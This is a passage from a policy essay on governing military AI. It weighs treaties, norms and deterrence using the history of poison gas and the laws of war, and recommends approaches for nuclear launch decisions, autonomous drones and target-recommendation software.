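Banning withdrawal during wartime can encourage states to leave a treaty early. Suppose that mines would be worth 30 to a country in a war and nothing in peacetime, and that the country would lose 6 by leaving the treaty. A country that cannot leave once war begins should leave now if it thinks the chance of war is above 20%, since 0.2 × 30 = 6. If it could instead suspend the treaty towards an attacker that used mines, it could wait. The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 fit this reasoning, because five states left while still at peace and Ukraine found that it was too late to leave. But suspension removes the rule's protection in the wars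 where people need it most. A suspension clause therefore makes more sense for weapons that mainly threaten soldiers than for mines, which keep killing farmers after the war ends.

### The two-tier approach under each shock

The two-tier approach bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the others. The Red Cross's proposal is similar but would ban unpredictable weapons. Crootof's advice to keep a ban narrow and clear supports this kind of division.

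| Part of the instrument | Technological shock | Political shock | Clause that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Drones that hunt mobile phones and so find people indirectly | A state that expects an invasion wants cheap drones to stop infantry | Define the ban by the people a target profile is likely to hit; allow suspension towards an attacker that breaks it |
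| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Better testing changes which weapons count as unpredictable | Small, because commanders rarely want such weapons | State the aim in the treaty and put the test standards in an annex |
| Limits on duration, area and types of target | Drones that fly faster make a time limit too generous | Armies that face heavy jamming want longer searches | Put figures in an annex that members can change by vote |
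| Human judgement and control | Decision-support systems reduce the human's part without removing it | Fear that the enemy will decide faster | Describe what the human must know and be able to do, whatever the machine is |

The ban on unpredictable weapons should survive a political shock best, as the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers did. It is more vulnerable to changes in technology, because if testing improves, some weapons will become predictable enough to move from the banned group to the regulated one. That is sensible if independent experts set the standard for predictability, but it creates a loophole if each defence ministry sets its own.

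The danger for the ban on targeting people is that states may leave it or never join. Its wording can last if it is based on who gets hit and not on how the sensor works. But a drone that hunts infantry can do much of what a minefield does, which is to let a small army hold ground against a larger one. The states that left the landmine ban for that reason would probably feel the same pressure over drones, and Ukraine, which is already at war, might not join at all.

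The second tier should hold up better politically, because an army can limit where and for how long a drone searches and still use it. The experts' September text calls for suitable limits without giving figures. New technology cannot make such limits obsolete, but almost any limit could count as suitable. Figures would constrain armies more, but they would need regular changes, and one state could block any change under the CCW's consensus rule. A treaty outside the CCW could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for making changes, although it would bind fewer military powers.

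Landmine treaties also suggest that the two tiers should be legally separate. Poland could leave the Ottawa ban in 2026 and still be subject to the 1996 limits because they were in a different agreement. If one treaty had contained both, leaving the ban would have meant leaving the limits too. For autonomous weapons, states could put the ban and the limits in two protocols that can be joined and left separately. But this would make the ban easier to leave, and some states would join only the milder protocol from the start. Negotiators could reduce the first problem by requiring two years' notice to leave the ban and only one to leave the limits.

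## Choosing and combining strategies for three uses of AI

A government can combine strategies that would each fail alone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if cheating yields 9 and the rival needs three rounds to discover it, a state holds back only if it gives the next round a weight of at least 0.91. A norm or a good defence that cuts the gain from 9 to 5 lowers the required weight to 0.79. Inspections that expose a breach after one round lower it to 0.75. The two measures together lower it to 0.50. A government that gives the next round a weight of 0.6 would therefore cheat under either measure alone but hold back under both.

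Poison gas is the best example of how these strategies work together in practice, because states have used threats, a norm and treaties against it for a century.

### A century of rules on poison gas

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas and biological weapons in war but, as Crawford (2018) points out in *International Law and the Problem of Change*, it did not stop states from developing, making or storing them. Because many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, the ban became in effect a promise not to use these weapons first, and each side's stockpile gave the other a reason to keep that promise. The promise held on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War.

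The Geneva Protocol offered much less protection to a country that could not retaliate. Iraq, which had joined in 1931, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja. The rule was clear and there was plenty of evidence that Iraq had broken it. But Iran had no comparable arsenal, and most powerful governments were more worried about an Iranian victory than about gas, so Iraq faced almost no punishment.

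The United States and the Soviet Union had supported a complete ban on chemical weapons since the late 1960s, although both had large stockpiles, and in 1990 they agreed to destroy most of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and 130 states signed within two days. It forbids possession as well as use and allows no reservations, so its members gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Inspectors check what members declare, and any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another. By 2018 the convention had 193 parties. Crawford, then a judge at the International Court of Justice, contrasts this with the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state helped to negotiate. He doubts that international law can change much unless the states most concerned want it to.

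Syria had joined the 1925 protocol but not the convention. In August 2012 Barack Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons would cross a red line. A year later rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States prepared to attack, Russia proposed that Syria surrender its stockpile instead, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. By the middle of 2014 it had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The American threat gave Syria a reason to join. Because the convention provided inspectors and a definition of compliance, the United States had a reason to call off the attack. The norm also helped, since even Russia was unwilling to defend the weapons.

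Syria then broke the treaty. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. After an attack on Douma a year later, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syria. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that assigned blame, and the convention's members waited until 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Investigators reported far fewer attacks after 2018, but by then the Syrian government had won back most of the areas it had been gassing, so the missile strikes may explain little of the decline.

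The combination therefore failed to protect many Syrians, though it did remove most of Syria's chemical arsenal, and no other government openly copied Syria. It also took 68 years to get from the Geneva Protocol to the Chemical Weapons Convention. An agreement on military AI would be even harder to negotiate, because many officers want drones, whereas few wanted gas, and because inspectors would find AI harder to detect than sarin, which leaves traces in soil and blood.

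### When states keep the laws of war

Gas could be an exception, so it helps to look at other rules of war. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), by the political scientist James Morrow, explains compliance mainly by reciprocity, meaning each side keeps a rule because it expects the other to respond to breaches. The paper uses the same 48 wars as his finding, mentioned earlier, that violations by one side almost always brought violations by the other.

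Morrow split each war into pairs of enemies and counted each pair twice, so Germany's conduct towards Britain is a separate case from Britain's towards Germany. In *Replication data for: Compliance with the Laws of War*, Morrow and Jo describe rating each case on nine issues, such as gas, prisoners and the treatment of civilians. They scored five aspects of compliance, including the quality of the evidence, and combined them into one measure. Morrow then looked for the conditions that went with better conduct.

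Treaties helped in two situations. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely. Democracies that had ratified were also more likely to comply, and Morrow interprets their ratification as a signal that they meant to. For other governments, ratification made no difference.

Compliance also varied by issue, and was lower where individual soldiers had more opportunity to break the rule themselves. For example, a guard can beat a prisoner without orders, while a gas attack requires chemical stocks and orders from above. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of his later book, reports that states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, mostly failed to limit attacks on civilians, and had a mixed record on prisoners.

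These correlations have more than one possible explanation. The states that ratify a treaty may be those that would have behaved well anyway. The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, illustrates his argument with German treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. Germany treated western prisoners much better than Soviet ones, more than half of whom died, and the Soviet Union had not ratified the relevant treaty. But Nazi leaders also regarded Slavs as inferior and planned to starve millions of them, so Soviet ratification probably would not have changed much.

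In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether the public pushes governments to obey the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the view that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same. But survey answers are weak evidence of what voters accept in a war.

Punishment can also come from countries that are not fighting. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* argues that warring governments are less likely to target civilians if they expect democratic outsiders to coerce them. Iraq had little reason to expect this in the 1980s, but Syria had more in 2013.

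Reciprocity depends on both sides agreeing on what the rule requires. In 1942 Japan passed a law that treated air raids on its territory as war crimes. An intelligence officer, Yoshinao Sato, later testified that the law was meant to deter further raids. On 15 August 1945, after the emperor had announced Japan's surrender and the raids were over, Sato's group beheaded 17 captured American airmen near Fukuoka. Japanese officials called the killings punishment for a crime, while the Americans called them murder. Morrow argues that public negotiation and ratification help because they show who shares an understanding of the limits. This matters more for military AI than for most subjects, because each side could mistake a software fault for a deliberate breach.

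If Morrow is right about individual opportunity, agreements should hold best for nuclear launch, where few people can give the order, and worst for targeting software, where every officer who approves a target can skip the check. For drones, the outcome depends on who controls the software that recognises people. If the manufacturer removes it before delivery, headquarters decides whether drones attack people autonomously, as with gas. Hundreds of crews make that decision if units write and install their own software in a workshop near the front.

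### Do declarations delay binding rules?

Campaigners worry that governments sign declarations to avoid treaties. The CCW's origins give them some reason to worry. In the 1970s Sweden, Mexico and other non-aligned states wanted to ban napalm, cluster bombs and several other conventional weapons. Britain and the United States opposed most of these bans but did not want to look inhumane, so they joined the negotiations to weaken the bans. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who studied the negotiations in British, American, French and Mexican archives, calls this "deflective cooperation".

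The sceptics helped move detailed discussion of weapons from a large diplomatic conference to meetings of experts in Lucerne and Lugano. About 45 delegations attended these meetings, compared with 125 at the conference. Soviet diplomats began to coordinate with American ones in late 1974. In 1977 a British negotiator wrote privately that the ideal would be "to be thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to help while ensuring that nothing progressed. That year a Mexican proposal for a permanent commission to review weapons won 59 votes to 32, two votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The resulting CCW of 1980 restricted mines and incendiary weapons. Its one outright ban covered weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, which reportedly no state possessed. The formal rules still allowed a two-thirds vote, but the sceptics obtained a gentlemen's agreement to seek consensus.

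Similar pressure achieved more in the same decade on protecting civilians in war. Mantilla's *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules* attributes the main rules to pressure from developing and socialist countries, and to powerful states that took the lead in drafting to save face. A government that joins talks for appearances can therefore end up with real obligations. Weak rules can also give campaigners something to attack, as the CCW's mine rules did before the Ottawa ban.

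None of this works unless governments care about being embarrassed. The United States and the Soviet Union cared how they looked because they were competing for the support of newly independent countries. In October 2026 the United States and Russia openly voted against negotiations on autonomous weapons, so they do not need a declaration to hide their opposition. Deflection is a more plausible worry with governments that praise the aim of a treaty and then ask for more discussion.

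A short calculation shows when a declaration is worth having even if it does slow a treaty. Suppose that a treaty would prevent B harmful strikes a year and a declaration would prevent g. Without a declaration, the chance of agreeing a treaty in any year is h₁, so the average wait is 1/h₁ years. With one, the chance is h₂. The declaration prevents more strikes overall if

g / B > 1 − h₂ / h₁.

If a declaration cuts the yearly chance of a treaty from 10% to 8%, the average wait for one grows from 10 years to 12.5. The declaration is then worth having only if it does at least 20% as much good as the treaty would. If it instead raises the chance of a treaty by settling definitions, it is worth having however little good it does on its own. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the yearly chance of a treaty, with or without a declaration, for any weapon.

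History also doesn't settle whether a more limited agreement helps or delays a binding treaty. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and the negotiations took another 20 years. That clause may have kept governments negotiating or given them an excuse to go slowly. Supporters of binding rules can guard against delay by continuing to draft a treaty, using a declaration's definitions, and by refusing any clause that postpones the treaty.

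### The four strategies compared

| | Deterrence | Norm | Regime extension | New treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | Days to months | Months | Months for a national order, years or decades for a protocol | 7 to 15 months of talks for recent bans, about 25 years for chemical weapons |
| Who joins | Nobody has to | States that like the text, and more of them if it is vague | The regime's members, including reluctant powers | Willing states, or rivals that both gain |
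| Precision | As clear as the threatening state makes it | Usually low | Moderate, because members read old rules differently | High, if negotiators agree on definitions |
| Verification | Each state's own intelligence | Whatever outsiders can see | Whatever the regime already has, which in the CCW means no inspectors | Can create inspectors if members will admit them |
| Ability to adapt | One government can change it overnight | Changes with practice, wanted or not | Interpretation moves quickly, protocols slowly | Slow, unless members can amend details by vote |
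| Cost of leaving | Lost credibility | Embarrassment | Notice, and a lost say in the regime | Notice, lost reputation and possible retaliation |

The strategies that start fastest are also the easiest to abandon, though some treaties are easier to leave than others. A party can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice, but the nuclear ban treaty requires 12 months' notice, and a departing member stays bound for as long as it is at war.

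The choices below are for a government such as the Netherlands or Brazil, which wants effective limits on military AI but can't impose them on the major powers. The American or Chinese government could use the same steps but would have better access to a bilateral deal.

### AI in nuclear launch decisions: start with a norm

1. **What would a rival gain?** Little, if it has time to decide. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. A system that launched automatically could have started a war.
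2. **Could anyone see a breach?** Probably not before a launch, so a treaty that depended on inspections would fail. A limit that states have their own reasons to keep does not need them.
3. **Who has to agree?** Nine states. Britain, China, France and the United States have already promised human control. Russia's position is less clear. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were killed, but accounts of it describe a crew in a bunker who made the final decision. North Korea is the most worrying case. Its 2022 nuclear law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This may only mean that officers have standing orders, but the wording allows for a machine.
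4. **Which strategies are left?** Threats would increase the fear that makes automation tempting. The CCW's experts do not cover nuclear command, and the governments that matter rejected the General Assembly's demands in December 2025. That leaves a norm that nuclear-armed states write themselves.

The second-best option is a binding agreement between the United States and China. It would be harder to abandon, but it would leave out North Korea, which has the most alarming law, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems ready to sign.

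The first step is to ask Britain and France to propose a common text to the other three nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The text should cover the warning data as well as the launch order, for example by requiring that no leader receive a launch recommendation based only on one automated system. It should avoid nuclear doctrine, on which the five disagree. When Crawford compared their policies in 2018, only China ruled out using nuclear weapons first.

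If Russia or China refuses, each willing state can write the rule into its own law, as the US Congress did in 2024, and publish the text. The law can't bind other states, but it gives their military planners specific wording to compare with their own procedures.

The choice should change if a state tests or announces a system that can launch missiles without a person. That would show that automation offered the state a real advantage, probably because it feared losing its missiles in a first strike. More statements would not help, so the state's rivals would have to make a first strike less likely to succeed, for instance by limiting missiles that could reach its forces within minutes. If the United States and China kept their new incident channel open through a dispute over Taiwan, a binding agreement would become the better choice.

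Some critics would choose deterrence. In 2019 the American nuclear specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that warning times were becoming so short that the United States should consider an automated nuclear response. The problem is real, since a president with six minutes may not decide well. But a country with submarines hidden at sea can wait to find out whether a warning is genuine, which is safer than trusting software to be right every time. Supporters of nuclear disarmament would instead object that a promise of human control makes nuclear weapons look acceptable.

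### Drones that attack people: a two-tier treaty

Deterrence is a poor fit for drones that choose their own targets, because each strike is small and it is hard to prove that no person chose the target. A norm would rely on little more than embarrassment to outweigh a large military advantage. Export controls can slow armed groups, but Russia and Ukraine make their own drones. The remaining option is a legal rule, in either a CCW protocol or a separate treaty, and it has to fit what armies are doing in Ukraine.

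The evidence from there is incomplete. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists 26 AI-enabled military systems from nine countries and classes 14 of them as deployed. One is the Russian Lancet, which crashes into its targets and can reportedly choose them autonomously. Another is the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter whose maker said in 2023 that it had carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator. The maker has reasons to exaggerate, and the same drone may have both a manual and an autonomous mode. Activists say armed drones that strike independently have appeared only in select instances, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

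Terminal guidance is much more common. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last stretch after jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints, an army needs about seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it, so armies facing jamming are unlikely to give it up.

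A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, because a person chose the target. A treaty could permit such drones, ban drones that search for people by themselves, and limit how long and where other autonomous drones may search for vehicles. For now, these rules would require armies to give up a capability that few of them seem to use widely.

The first step is to propose this wording when the CCW's experts meet on 1 March 2027. At the same time, a small group of states should prepare the same text for use elsewhere. A Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's reporting lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol in November. Ukraine would be a valuable partner because no other supporter has as much experience of fighting with these drones, and its officers could say which limits would be workable.

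If the experts' 2028 report does not recommend a binding protocol, supporters should take the draft to the General Assembly or a host country. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that some former military officials already want states to be prepared for this. A separate treaty should forbid members from selling banned drones and give a member the right to suspend the ban when fighting an attacker that uses them. Without that right, states near Russia would have the same reason to stay out that five of them had for leaving the mine ban.

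The second-best option is a non-binding CCW text that the United States would accept. States would not ratify such a text, so it could not produce the better conduct that Morrow found among democracies that had ratified a treaty, or the closer reciprocity he found between enemies that had both ratified one. But he also found that ratification did not change how other governments behaved, so there is little reason to expect much from Russia even if it signed a treaty. A non-binding text would be the better choice if the major powers owned more than about three-quarters of these weapons and followed it.

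Three developments should make a government reconsider.

- Wreckage regularly shows drones that hunt people with no radio or cable link to a pilot. The ban would then cost armies much more, and limits on area and duration might be all that states could still agree on.
- Ukraine turns against the proposal, which would suggest that the line is in the wrong place.
- Independent tests show that autonomous drones hit fewer civilians than human pilots do in the same conditions. This would weaken the case for a ban on targeting people, though not the case for limits.

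A treaty that requires human control cannot be expected to stop deliberate murder. UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian forces in Kherson had committed crimes against humanity by attacking civilians with short-range drones. Human control did not protect those civilians, because the pilots could see on camera whom they were attacking. A critic might therefore prefer to spend the effort on jammers and on prosecuting the people responsible. But the treaty would also make prosecutions easier, because prosecutors can trace an attack to a pilot more easily than to the several companies and units that helped to write a target profile.

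Many campaigners would leave the CCW now. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called the CCW's decision "pushing the can down the road", Channel NewsAsia reported. During a two-year wait, armies could adopt the weapons the treaty is meant to ban. The schedule above makes sense only if the outside text is ready when the CCW's report comes out.

### Software that recommends targets: extend the law through military orders

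The most detailed account of targeting software in a war comes from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Gaza, which the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published in April 2024. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male, though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its databases only helped analysts, who had to verify each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to check either account.

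If the officers' figures are right, the errors would amount to about 3,700 people. The shorter checks saved surprisingly little time. Checking 37,000 names takes one officer about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. A team of ten could do the ten-minute checks in 77 eight-hour days, and an army that can bomb thousands of targets could assign ten more analysts. The benefit of skipping the longer check is speed in the first weeks.

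The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 shows the same pressure. American commanders said their forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the operation, confirmed that his staff were using AI tools to sift data and said humans would always make the final decision on what to strike. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 150 people according to Iranian officials. Early press reports on the military's inquiry said that the United States was probably responsible and that outdated target data was to blame. The reports did not establish whether software had proposed the target. An AI system can repeat a database error very quickly, but people made similar mistakes long before AI.

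States need rules that bind the officer who approves the strike. A new treaty would take years, and its members could not observe decisions inside each other's command posts. Deterrence fails because it also depends on observing those decisions. The law already requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and governments can extend it most quickly by ordering their own forces to meet a specific standard.

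Several governments have already accepted a basis for this. The Belfer Center group notes that the Pentagon adopted traceability as one of five principles for military AI in 2020, and NATO included it in its own list in 2021. Britain and India have published similar principles, but China has not formalised any. In the European Union, the AI Act would be the obvious legal route, but it excludes systems made only for military use.

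So the first move is a military order that turns "traceable" into specific duties.

- The system records each recommendation, who approved it, when, and what else that person looked at.
- An officer confirms each human target with at least one source that did not feed the software.
- Auditors examine a random sample of approvals every week and report to someone outside the unit.

The audit can be small. If 10% of approvals are wrong, auditors who check a random sample of 30 will find at least one error about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), provided they can find out who each target really was. The government should then ask its allies to adopt the same order before it shares targeting intelligence with them.

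If allies refuse, the fallback is to make intelligence, spare parts or weapons sales conditional on their agreement. This adds a little deterrence by outsiders. Software suppliers may also have influence, because smaller armies license commercial models instead of building their own. But the Belfer Center group says that Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped earlier bans on military use.

The second-best option is a norm, such as a stronger text at the supporters' meeting in Nairobi in April 2027. It would reach more countries, and states could agree on it within months. But there is already general wording on human involvement, and a 20-second approval satisfies it. A declaration would be more useful once a few armies had tried a detailed order and could show that it worked.

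If audits instead found that careful reviewers caught hardly any of the software's mistakes, perhaps because they had learned to trust it, more checking would achieve little. The government should then let the software recommend only military objects, such as tanks and launchers, and not individual people. If a government found that an ally had falsified its records, it should stop relying on shared orders and push for binding rules with outside investigators.

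Some critics would regulate this software and drones together. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes extra oversight for any system that depends on modern AI and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether it fires or only advises. Lavender would fall under the same rules as the Lancet. An army could then not escape the rules on autonomous weapons by having a hurried officer approve a weapon's decisions and calling the result decision support. But a treaty covering both would have to win over every government that wants either kind of system.

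Kritski and Almeida would object to leaving the rules to armed forces. They think civil society must take part, and that governments have historically accepted controls out of fear of extreme harm. The Gaza reports support their distrust. A government that wants fast approvals is unlikely to order its own officers to slow down, and its audits will reach whatever conclusions it wants. Only outside pressure is then likely to work, and it has to come from a country the government depends on. For Israel, that is the United States, which supplies most of Israel's imported weapons and used its own AI tools in Iran.
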